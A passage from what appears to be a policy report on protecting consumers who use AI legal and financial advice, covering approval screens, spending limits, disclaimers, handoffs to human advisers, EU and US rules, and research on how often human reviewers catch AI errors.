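| Deadline | The 4.5% offer closes on Friday. Missing it leaves the savings where they are. |
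| Reversibility | The saver can transfer again later, but may not be able to get the old rate back. |

Consumers can help most with checking facts, because they know their own circumstances better than any reviewer does. A tenant will see at once that a draft letter gives the wrong moving-out date. The clients of Garfield.Law, who approve each step of a debt claim, know whether their customer has paid the invoice. They are much less likely to know whether a letter states the law correctly.

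Even on facts, people leave out things they don't realise are important. In a small experiment in *LexPilot* (2026), a study of Chinese legal chatbots, eight law students and eight other undergraduates read the facts of real civil cases for two minutes per case, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Their messages were of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the facts that experts considered essential to the dispute, while the others included 68.1%. People remember their own disputes better than a case they have just read, so the percentages may not carry over. The gap is still a reason for an approval screen to list what the service does not know, as the table does with the exit charge. A tenant who sees "We have not checked whether your landlord protected the deposit" can find out.

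### Limits set in advance

An agent that asks for approval at every step saves its user little effort, so some services accept a general instruction instead. Mills reports that the American investment platform Robinhood lets customers connect their own AI agents, which can trade according to criteria the customer sets and spend on a credit card.

The members of the public whom Keating and Gosling consulted about legal services insisted that AI should take no consequential action without "informed prior consent". A standing instruction always gives consent in advance, but that consent becomes less informed over time.

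Imagine that in January a customer tells an agent to keep $2,000 in cash and invest the rest of each month's pay in shares. In June she loses her job. The agent invests her redundancy money the day it arrives, within the limits she set, although she would now want to keep it all in cash. Small permissions also add up. A limit of $100 per purchase allows $3,000 a month if the agent buys something every day. By June the developer may also have replaced the underlying model with one she didn't try out in January.

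Mills warns that consumers who only approve or observe an AI agent's actions see less of what happens and may miss poor treatment, and that sellers' systems could manipulate the agent. But Mills also argues that an agent the consumer controls could filter out a seller's manipulative prompts and compare products more consistently than a tired person would.

It makes more sense for an agent to ask for approval only before unusual or irreversible steps, such as paying someone new, borrowing or selling a long-term investment, than before every purchase, since someone who approves thirty purchases a month will probably stop reading the requests. The consumer's instruction should also have a cap on total spending and an expiry date. British open banking, which lets apps connect to bank accounts, offers precedents for both. In 2021 the FCA decided that apps reading a customer's account data should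 ask the customer to reconfirm consent every 90 days. For some recurring payments, customers can set a maximum per payment and per month. The bank enforces these limits, which matters because an agent that misreads its instructions may misread its limits too.

### Whether laypeople can judge the advice

Consumers' approval protects them only if they are more likely to approve good advice than bad. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how willing people in the UK were to act on legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers, using answers from both to the same 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

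In the first experiment, 50 people who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Another 50 who were told the source rated them about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. When 78 new people took the unlabelled test, they again rated ChatGPT higher, by 7.08 to 6.82. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so recognising an AI's style is evidently a different skill from judging its advice.

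The differences in rating are small, and the experiments did not score the answers for accuracy, so they don't show that people preferred wrong advice. But some of the published answers would be hard for a consumer to judge. One question came from someone whose council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council to avoid fines. The lawyer explained that most fences that meet the height rules need no planning permission, whatever their colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Both answers cite legislation and sound assured, so a reader without legal training has no obvious way to tell that ChatGPT's may have overlooked the best argument.

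Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, could measure the quality of decisions because they had an expert's answer to compare them with. They analysed results from 60 people, who each played an investor described in a short text. An AI adviser asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares, which the participant ranked. The researchers scored each ranking by how closely it matched the expert's, where 1 is the same order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order.

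| AI adviser | Average match with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Given no information about the investor | 0.11 |
| Personalised, all participants | 0.31 |
| Personalised, preferences mostly understood | 0.48 |
| Personalised, preferences mostly misunderstood | −0.23 |

When the adviser misunderstood what investors wanted, it tended to steer them towards the wrong shares. Yet participants hardly distinguished between the personalised adviser and the one that knew nothing about them, rating their understanding of participants' needs at 5.72 and 5.76 out of 7 respectively. In a second comparison, people were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one, though their rankings matched the expert's less well after they talked to the extroverted one.

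The study was small, and its model, Llama 3.1 8B, was modest even by 2024 standards. A current model would probably misunderstand fewer investors, but investors would be no better at noticing when it misunderstood them.

People do not always follow AI advice fully, however. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, recruited 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions in which they choose the investments and bear the risk. Each divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, saw one of two AI recommendations and could then revise the choice. One recommendation was aggressive and the other conservative, although both came from OpenAI models given identical information. Of the participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. Overall, the two groups' final portfolios differed by about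 37% as much as the two recommendations did.

Consumers who follow advice only partly limit the harm from bad advice, but they also lose some of the benefit of good advice. Many approvals don't allow partial reliance at all. A tenant, for example, must accept or reject a settlement as a whole. The experiment also bears on the design of approval screens, because showing half the participants a short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect on how far they followed the advice.

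The most direct evidence on spotting errors comes from health. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, five of which contained advice the researchers had classed as inaccurate. Depending on the exchange, 11% to 36% of participants judged the inaccurate advice accurate, and a further 11% to 31% were neutral. Participants did trust the inaccurate advice much less than the accurate advice. Their trust in the answers had no significant link to their past use of chatbots for medical advice or their confidence in understanding health information. No clinician checked which answers were right. Most people also know more about common ailments such as heartburn than about legal rules such as limitation periods, so the results may overstate how well consumers would spot errors in legal advice.

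### Mistaken beliefs about protection

People have less reason to check an AI's answer if they think it is regulated. In the FCA survey of young investors, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the official schemes if AI advice went wrong. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. These mistakes are understandable because the two kinds of tool can look much the same on a phone.

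Older adults are not reliably better informed. In the nationally representative survey for Mills, only about two in five people correctly identified the protection available when using a general AI tool for financial advice. One focus group member asked about a bad investment made by AI: "Is there regulation or any back up? Or is it on you still?"

An approval screen could answer that question in one line, for instance by stating that the user cannot complain to the ombudsman about this recommendation. That is more specific than a warning that AI can make mistakes, which most of the young investors already knew. Of the young investors, 86% also understood that they should check the AI's sources, but the survey did not directly measure how many do.

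### Whether disclaimers change behaviour

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to AI errors while trying to get something done. General warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects.

In the randomised trial *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read an opposing argument attributed to ChatGPT. Some also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The trial is weaker evidence about consumers than its title suggests. The students had medical training and seldom took the AI's advice in either group, so there was little reliance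 for a warning to reduce. The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

More elaborate warnings change attitudes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or cards about the risks of using language models. Each card stayed on the screen for at least five seconds, and participants rated its importance. The cards reduced trust in AI for health information by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and cards specific to health reduced it further. But overall, they did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Participants who knew more about AI gained confidence, while those who disliked analytical thinking lost it. The experiment measured only attitudes, so it is unclear whether anyone would have acted differently.

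Some evidence also favours warnings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified pictures of tissue samples as diseased or healthy. Warning them about AI errors reduced the bias they picked up from a faulty AI. The task may explain the difference from legal and financial advice. Participants were told that the proportion of dark or light cells indicated the disease, so after a warning they could check the picture themselves. A tenant warned about a chatbot's account of housing law has nothing comparable to check it against.

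That would fit Blanchard and colleagues' finding that people did better with links to sources, which make checking easier. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail also helped people find errors. Explanations alone sometimes made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Users in the GOV.UK Chat trials appreciated features that let them check an answer against the official page, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In a deposit dispute, a note such as "This answer applies only in England; check the date your tenancy ended" gives the tenant something to check.

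A warning can also put consumers off good advice, so it is useful only if it mainly lowers their trust in wrong answers. In the worked example, suppose a warning leads consumers to discard 20% of the 300 wrong answers each week. This prevents 60 × $400 = $24,000 of loss without paying any reviewers. But if consumers also discard 5% of the 9,700 correct answers, each worth $50 to them, they lose 485 × $50 = $24,250, which leaves them $250 worse off overall.

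### Handing the conversation to a person

A consumer who doubts an answer may not be able to resolve the doubt alone. Some people testing GOV.UK Chat wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records. In March 2026 the service could not arrange that, though the Government Digital Service was working towards connecting users to the right department's staff in the same chat.

Asking for a person should be easy. A visible button on every screen is better than a phrase the user has to guess, and people who struggle with typing or English need a telephone number. The service should not make users explain why they want a person, because many will feel only vaguely uneasy. It should also tell them the likely wait before they join the queue.

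The person who takes over needs the whole conversation, the documents and any draft. A summary saves time but can repeat the original mistake, because software that never asked about deposit protection will probably leave it out of the summary too. The adviser also needs to know what the AI told the consumer to be able to correct it. Debt advisers told Mills about clients who had received wrong information from general AI services and had to be steered back to a safer course. Misinformation can keep influencing people's decisions after it has been corrected, so the adviser may need to explain what was wrong with the earlier answer as well as give the right one.

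That person must have the authority to act, because a call handler who can only repeat the AI agent's answer cannot help a customer whose agent is about to sell her investments. Staff should be able to change the advice, stop a payment or filing that has not yet gone through, and retract a letter where possible. The agent should pause the disputed action as soon as the customer asks for help.

Lastly, the time limit for a human reply has to follow the consumer's deadline, not the provider's usual response time. Suppose a tenant in England receives an ordinary money claim from a former landlord and has 14 days to respond. If he asks for a person on day 12, a reply within three working days could come too late to prevent a judgment against him. The service should ask for the date on the court papers when it takes the request, then put urgent cases first. It can also tell him how to protect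 his position while he waits. In this kind of claim, a defendant who acknowledges the papers within the 14 days normally gets 28 days to file a defence.

### European rights to human intervention

EU law gives consumers no general right to insist on a person when a business uses a chatbot, as LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) notes. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people should be able to request human intervention whenever an AI-based decision may significantly affect them. Two recent directives create such rights in parts of finance. Neither applies in the UK, where the right comes from the data protection rules described earlier.

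The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) rewrites the rules on financial services sold at a distance, and member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. A seller must explain the proposed contract well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits their needs and finances. If the seller does this through online tools, such as a chatbot or automated adviser, the consumer has the right, on request, to human intervention before signing. In justified cases the right continues after the contract begins. The person who intervenes must use the same language as the pre-contract information.

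The right belongs to a customer of the company selling the product. Someone who asks a general chatbot which policy to buy, and then buys it elsewhere, has the right to reach a person at the insurer but not at the chatbot's developer. Where a more specific EU law has its own rules on explanations, those apply instead of the directive's. The directive does not set a response time or require the person to have particular qualifications, so a provider could comply with the wording and still offer a poor handoff.

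The same directive makes some approvals easier to undo. Online sellers must provide a clearly labelled function that lets consumers withdraw from the contract, usually within 14 days, or 30 for a personal pension. The right to withdraw does not cover products whose price depends on market movements, such as shares, so it would not help the Robinhood customer whose agent bought the wrong fund.

Member states had to apply Directive 2023/2225, on consumer credit, from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can obtain an explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit after automated processing must tell the applicant so and explain how to contest the refusal.

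Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee confirm each score. Mortgages and most loans above €100,000 fall outside the directive. The right also applies only to the lender's decisions, so a review of the lender's assessment would do little for someone who was granted an expensive loan after a chatbot wrongly advised them to take it out.

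### American banks and the "doom loop"

In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported that more than 98 million people had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It also used customers' complaints to describe "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no route to a person. The complaints show that this happens but not how often, and most bank chatbots at the time relied on fixed scripts or simpler language software. A current model would correctly interpret more of what customers type, but the bank would still decide whether they could reach a person.

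The report also warned that customers may invoke a legal right without using legal words. Someone who types "I never made this payment" may be reporting an unauthorised transfer, which the bank must then investigate, and a late report can increase the amount of the loss the customer has to bear. If the chatbot treats the message as a general question about payments, the customer may believe they have reported the transfer when nobody at the bank has read the message.

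The 2023 report did not bind banks, and its findings did not lead to a rule. In August 2024 the CFPB announced plans to require companies to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, and to curb chatbots that trap people, but it had not issued the rule when its leadership changed in early 2025. That May it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2023 opinion on how large banks should answer customers' requests for information about their accounts. The statute behind that opinion still requires a timely response.

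### People who do not know to ask

Even an excellent handoff starts with a suspicion. In the worked example, suppose 30% of the people who receive one of the 300 wrong answers suspect that something is off. Half of those ask for a person, 80% of those who ask get one in time, and the person catches 70% of the errors:

300 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 25 errors stopped

If everyone who had doubts asked for a person, and every request succeeded in time, the total number of errors stopped would rise to 63. The other 210 people had no doubts and would not have pressed the button even if it were more prominent. Routed review stopped 158 errors with the same catch rate because it did not depend on the consumer becoming suspicious.

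The people who most need to ask for a supervisor may be the least likely to do so. Mills reports that about a quarter of adults trust AI to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them. This includes a group, 7% of all adults, who also lack confidence in using it, and whom Mills considers vulnerable to over-reliance. Confident, sceptical users will ask for a supervisor, but a frightened tenant who gets a fluent and reassuring answer may not, because she feels she has already been helped.

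A service can increase requests for a person by asking a specific question at the right moment. A tenant can easily decline a general offer such as "Would you like to speak to someone?", but asking "Have you received anything with a court's name on it?" may reveal a case that needs a person today, even if the tenant thought the letter was another reminder from the landlord. A few days later, the service can ask whether the landlord replied and what the reply said, which may reveal a mistake while there is still time to correct it.

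For the most serious topics, the service can make speaking to a person the default. For example, it can book a call with an adviser for every tenant who mentions a court date and let them cancel. Some will cancel because they trust the answer they already have, but the rest will have someone qualified check it even if they haven't noticed an error.

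## How often human reviewers catch errors

Speaking to a qualified person helps a tenant only if that person notices what is wrong with the AI's answer. The worked example assumes that reviewers catch 70% of material errors. Few studies have measured this rate for legal or financial advice, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as bankers assessing loans, doctors answering clinical questions and students searching a screen for a rare letter. In these tasks, the catch rate varies considerably with how often errors occur and what the reviewer can see.

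### Skill and readiness to object

Signal detection theory, which grew out of early work on radar, separates a reviewer's skill from their readiness to object. Every draft arouses some level of suspicion. Drafts with a material error arouse more on average, but some sound drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and faulty drafts, the distance between the two curves measures skill. Psychologists call this distance sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"):

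d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In the worked example, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.2. A reviewer who objected at random would have a d′ of zero.

The same reviewer can get very different results by moving the threshold. Every row below has a d′ of about 2.2 and uses the example's 10,000 weekly answers, 300 of them wrong.

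| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors stopped | Correct answers rejected or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to object | 50% | 1.5% | 150 | about 150 |
| As in the example | 70% | 5% | 210 | 485 |
| Quick to object | 90% | 19% | 270 | about 1,820 |

A provider that reports only a 90% catch rate may therefore have reviewers who flag too many answers as wrong, rather than ones who are skilled at finding errors. An approval rate, such as Caddy's 80%, doesn't measure reviewers' skill or their tendency to flag too much.

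The threshold at which a reviewer should object depends on the costs. Suppose an objection always leads to a correct answer, a missed error costs the consumer $400 and a needless objection costs $70. Objecting is then worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 70 ÷ (70 + 400), or about 15%. If a missed error in an eviction defence costs $40,000, the threshold falls to about 0.2%, so the reviewer should object even when an error seems very unlikely.

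A single d′ also averages a reviewer's sensitivity across very different kinds of error. A reviewer who sees only the draft may have no sensitivity to a missing fact, in which case extra caution only adds false alarms.

### What happens when errors become rare

Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 3% to 0.3%, while the reviewer's skill and threshold stay the same. With *e*, *c* and *f* standing for the error rate, catch rate and false alarm rate, as in the approval-rate formula:

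share of objections that are right = *e* × *c* ÷ (*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

If 3% of drafts are faulty, 210 of the 695 weekly objections are right, or 30%, but if 0.3% are faulty, only 21 of about 520 are right, or 4%. At the lower rate, a full-time reviewer who reads 400 answers a week would object to about 20 sound drafts and, in most weeks, to one faulty draft or none. Reviewers who are wrong that often will probably become more reluctant to object.

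In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, who attribute it mainly to a higher threshold for reporting a target rather than a loss of skill.

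Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for common or rare targets, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. A manager can lower reviewers' threshold by asking them to object more readily, but that instruction does little when their minds are wandering.

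Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time. People who got feedback on each answer became reluctant to report the rare category, while those without feedback often stretched it to cover items they would previously have left out. Reviewers of advice seldom learn what happened to the consumer, so as serious errors become rare, some may start treating clumsy wording as an error. The low-prevalence effect is a good reason to measure catch rates again after a model improves, but reading a letter differs from scanning an X-ray, so the laboratory figures can't predict how far those rates will fall.

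Better AI also gives reviewers less reason to make an effort. Dell'Acqua models this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In a simplified version, careful checking always produces the right answer, but the reviewer checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds 5%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and all the final answers are right. If the AI is right 97% of the time, the reviewer checks nothing, so only 97% of the final answers are right.

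Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, and checked their answers against real people's test scores. Some recruiters had no AI help, while others received perfect predictions or recommendations that they knew were about 85% or 75% accurate. Those with the 85% AI put in less effort and made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% AI, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. The experiment used simple yes-or-no recommendations and a far less accurate AI than a good advice service would, but any reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on how carefully they read has the same incentive to put in less effort when the AI is more accurate.

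A more accurate model is still better for consumers, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If errors fall from 300 to 30 a week and the catch rate drops from 70% to 50%, only 15 errors reach consumers instead of 90. But the review becomes less valuable, because it now prevents $6,000 of loss a week at a cost of $50,000. It is dangerous to rely on a 70% catch rate for the rare error that makes someone lose their home when nobody has measured that rate since the model improved.

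### Whether reviewers improve on the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone by 0.23.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One team found both patterns when it ran the same experiment on different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest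 that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

Most of those experiments predate current language models, but newer ones show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and had included 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The human checks on the agents' work were small. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the analysis does not show that dividing the work was the cause.

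The choice of reviewer therefore matters for consumer advice. A housing specialist who knows more about tenancies than the model is like the bird-watchers, while a generalist checking a strong model on pension tax may be closer to the people judging hotel reviews. But neither average measures how often reviewers catch errors, and a small loss of overall accuracy could be worth accepting if the reviewer stops the ruinous ones.

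Four field studies examine lending and investment, which are closer to this report's subject. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank. Each banker advised on ten personal loans as possible investments for customers, first alone and then after seeing an AI's risk rating. The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few bankers.

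The researchers then gave customers real money to invest and offered them advice from either the AI or a banker working with it. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially on riskier loans. In a further online experiment, the researchers traced this to emotional trust, not to a belief that the advice was more accurate. The extra trust left customers better off in this case, but in general it makes people more likely to act on both good advice and errors a reviewer missed.

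In another experiment, loan evaluators and an algorithm together did outperform either alone. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied how much information evaluators had about each application and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu attributed the gains to a small number of well-chosen corrections. Seeing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them notice when the reasons contradicted one another. The corrections mainly approved good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, but too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

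Lu and Zhang found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators at an Asian microloan company decided best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that small-business loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when a decision used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to reduce to figures. This supports giving reviewers of AI advice the whole conversation or the chance to question the consumer. The evidence on explanations applies less well to AI advice, because a lending algorithm's reasons show which factors drove its score, while a language model can give fluent reasons that don't reflect how it reached its answer.

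### Whether reviewers resist bad recommendations

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes a 2023 experiment on how professionals respond to a biased AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

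One group of participants decided alone, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a generic AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both AIs equally. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those with the fair AI did not, and the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

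Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants ignored much of the AI's useful advice but still absorbed some of its prejudice. Choosing between applicants is unlike checking a letter against housing law, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how often reviewers catch errors in advice. Knowing about a general fault in the AI did not enable participants to correct for it in individual cases, which is more relevant to reviewing advice. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

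A study of doctors comes closer to the review of written advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the model's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

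The physicians also judged whether the linked sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported the model. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers looked well supported, so harder questions may have had more plausible sources. Still, these were specialists who had already reached the right answer, and they usually gave it up when the wrong one appeared to have a source behind it. An adviser who reads an AI draft without first working out an answer has no answer of their own to compare it with.

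Lawyers describe a similar difficulty. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, one lawyer recalled asking commercial research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but the case did not support it. Other participants found misleading summaries like this harder to detect than invented citations. Interviews can't show how often reviewers catch errors. Neither can the National Debtline pilots, in which advisers found faults in more than half of the AI's letters, because nobody counted the faults they missed. There seems to be no comparable experiment with tax preparers, although tax returns would be among the easier documents to use because many errors in them can be checked against a definite right answer.

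### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, doubts that rules requiring human review protect people at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Citing research on automation bias and inconsistent overrides, he argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies cause harm by making a flawed system look acceptable because a person is in charge of it, and by letting the agencies and companies responsible for the system shift blame to the employee who approved the output.

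Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny before adopting the system. He does not propose removing the human reviewer. He was writing about governments, but a company can similarly sell advice from a weak model by advertising that a qualified adviser checks it. Among the German bank's customers, a banker's involvement made the advice more persuasive but not measurably more accurate, which shows why such advertising might work.

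Defenders of review can point to the loan evaluators and physicians, who did improve decisions when they had good information and could see the basis for a recommendation. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require proof that oversight works. This proposal answers Green's claim that people can't perform the task, but it accepts much of his remedy. A reviewer can meet every legal test of meaningful review described earlier even if no one has measured how many errors they catch.

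The other reply is that review has value beyond accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with preventing discrimination. A tenant who may lose their home has a reason to want a person to consider their case and answer for the result, even if software would be right slightly more often. This argument is stronger for decisions about people than for advice, because an adviser has no power over the tenant, who may prefer a quick answer to a considerate one. It also depends on reviewers paying attention, because one who approves a draft in ten seconds has not considered the tenant's case or taken responsibility in a sense the tenant would recognise.

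The effect of a review rule depends on what the provider would do without it. If the provider would otherwise withhold a poor service, a reviewer who catches half of its errors has helped expose consumers to the other half. If the provider would launch the service anyway, the same reviewer halves the harm. The second case is common, since general chatbots already give advice with no review. Green's worry applies most to new services that could not get permission or customers without promising human review.

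### Changes to the reviewer's task

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is meant to stop that answer from shaping their judgement. *To Trust or to Think?* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but people liked them less. However, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), a smaller study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found that committing to a provisional reading made them less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and no better at telling when it was right.

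An adviser who writes a full answer before reading the AI's draft loses most of the time the AI saves. A quicker method is to read the consumer's question and note the important facts before opening the draft. A housing adviser who has written "deposit protected?" is more likely to notice if the draft never mentions deposit protection.

Linked sources make checking faster, and the physicians in the dermatology study improved overall with them. That study had no group that saw the model's answers without links, so it can't show how much of the improvement the links caused. Links help most when an answer misquotes a figure, and less when the source is accurate but does not apply, as when a page on ordinary tenancies supports an answer to someone in public housing. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* reports a related online experiment with consumers, in which some credit decisions rested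 on incorrect data and others on flawed logic. How well an explanation helped people judge a decision depended on which kind of error the decision contained. Reviewers should therefore record whether a source applies to the consumer, as well as whether it contains the quoted rule.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence, but the effect of highlighting uncertain passages may depend on how those passages are chosen. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers correct AI-written code. Highlighting words that the model had given a low probability did not help, but the programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked parts that a separate model predicted a programmer would need to edit. An advice service could train such a predictor on its reviewers' past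 corrections, but those corrections would not include the errors reviewers had missed. Highlights also cannot mark information that the draft left out.

Planted errors have better experimental support as a remedy for inattention. Airport scanners already insert images of fake weapons into scans of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a similar method with 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the real displays. Adding 50 test displays, either scattered among 250 real ones or grouped in the middle, helped students find more of the real targets without increasing false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes, however, that in earlier work bursts of frequent targets with feedback had increased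 false alarms as well as catches.

When students looked for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the tests. A service that plants only wrong figures may therefore train its reviewers to find only those errors. It should also plant answers that omit a deadline or assume the wrong part of the UK. In the worked example with a 0.3% error rate, adding 300 planted drafts a week would raise the share of faulty drafts to about 3.2%, and reviewing them would cost $1,500.

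Planting errors in drafts also lets a service measure how often its reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the service can be 95% confident that their catch rate for similar errors is between about 60% and 78%. The software has to hold back every planted draft, even if the reviewer approves it, so that the test doesn't mislead a consumer.

The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery, and it is mixed. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had introduced one and found that the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that chance could explain. A common interpretation is that a checklist does little when people fill it in by habit. In reviewing advice, a checklist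 can name things that may be missing, which nothing else on the reviewer's screen will do. Reviewers are likely to think harder about four or five questions specific to deposits than about thirty that apply to every case.

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. If either can object, the false alarm rate nearly doubles, to almost 10%. In the worked example, the second reviewer costs another $50,000 a week and stops 63 more errors, which is worthwhile only if the average error costs more than about $800. These figures assume independence, but real reviewers are not independent, because neither can see a fact that the draft leaves out. Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets and another in which a second searcher did not. A service that uses a second reviewer for its most serious cases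 should at least hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided.

All these measures take time, and a reviewer with a heavy workload will skip whichever of them the software allows.

### An AI checker before the human

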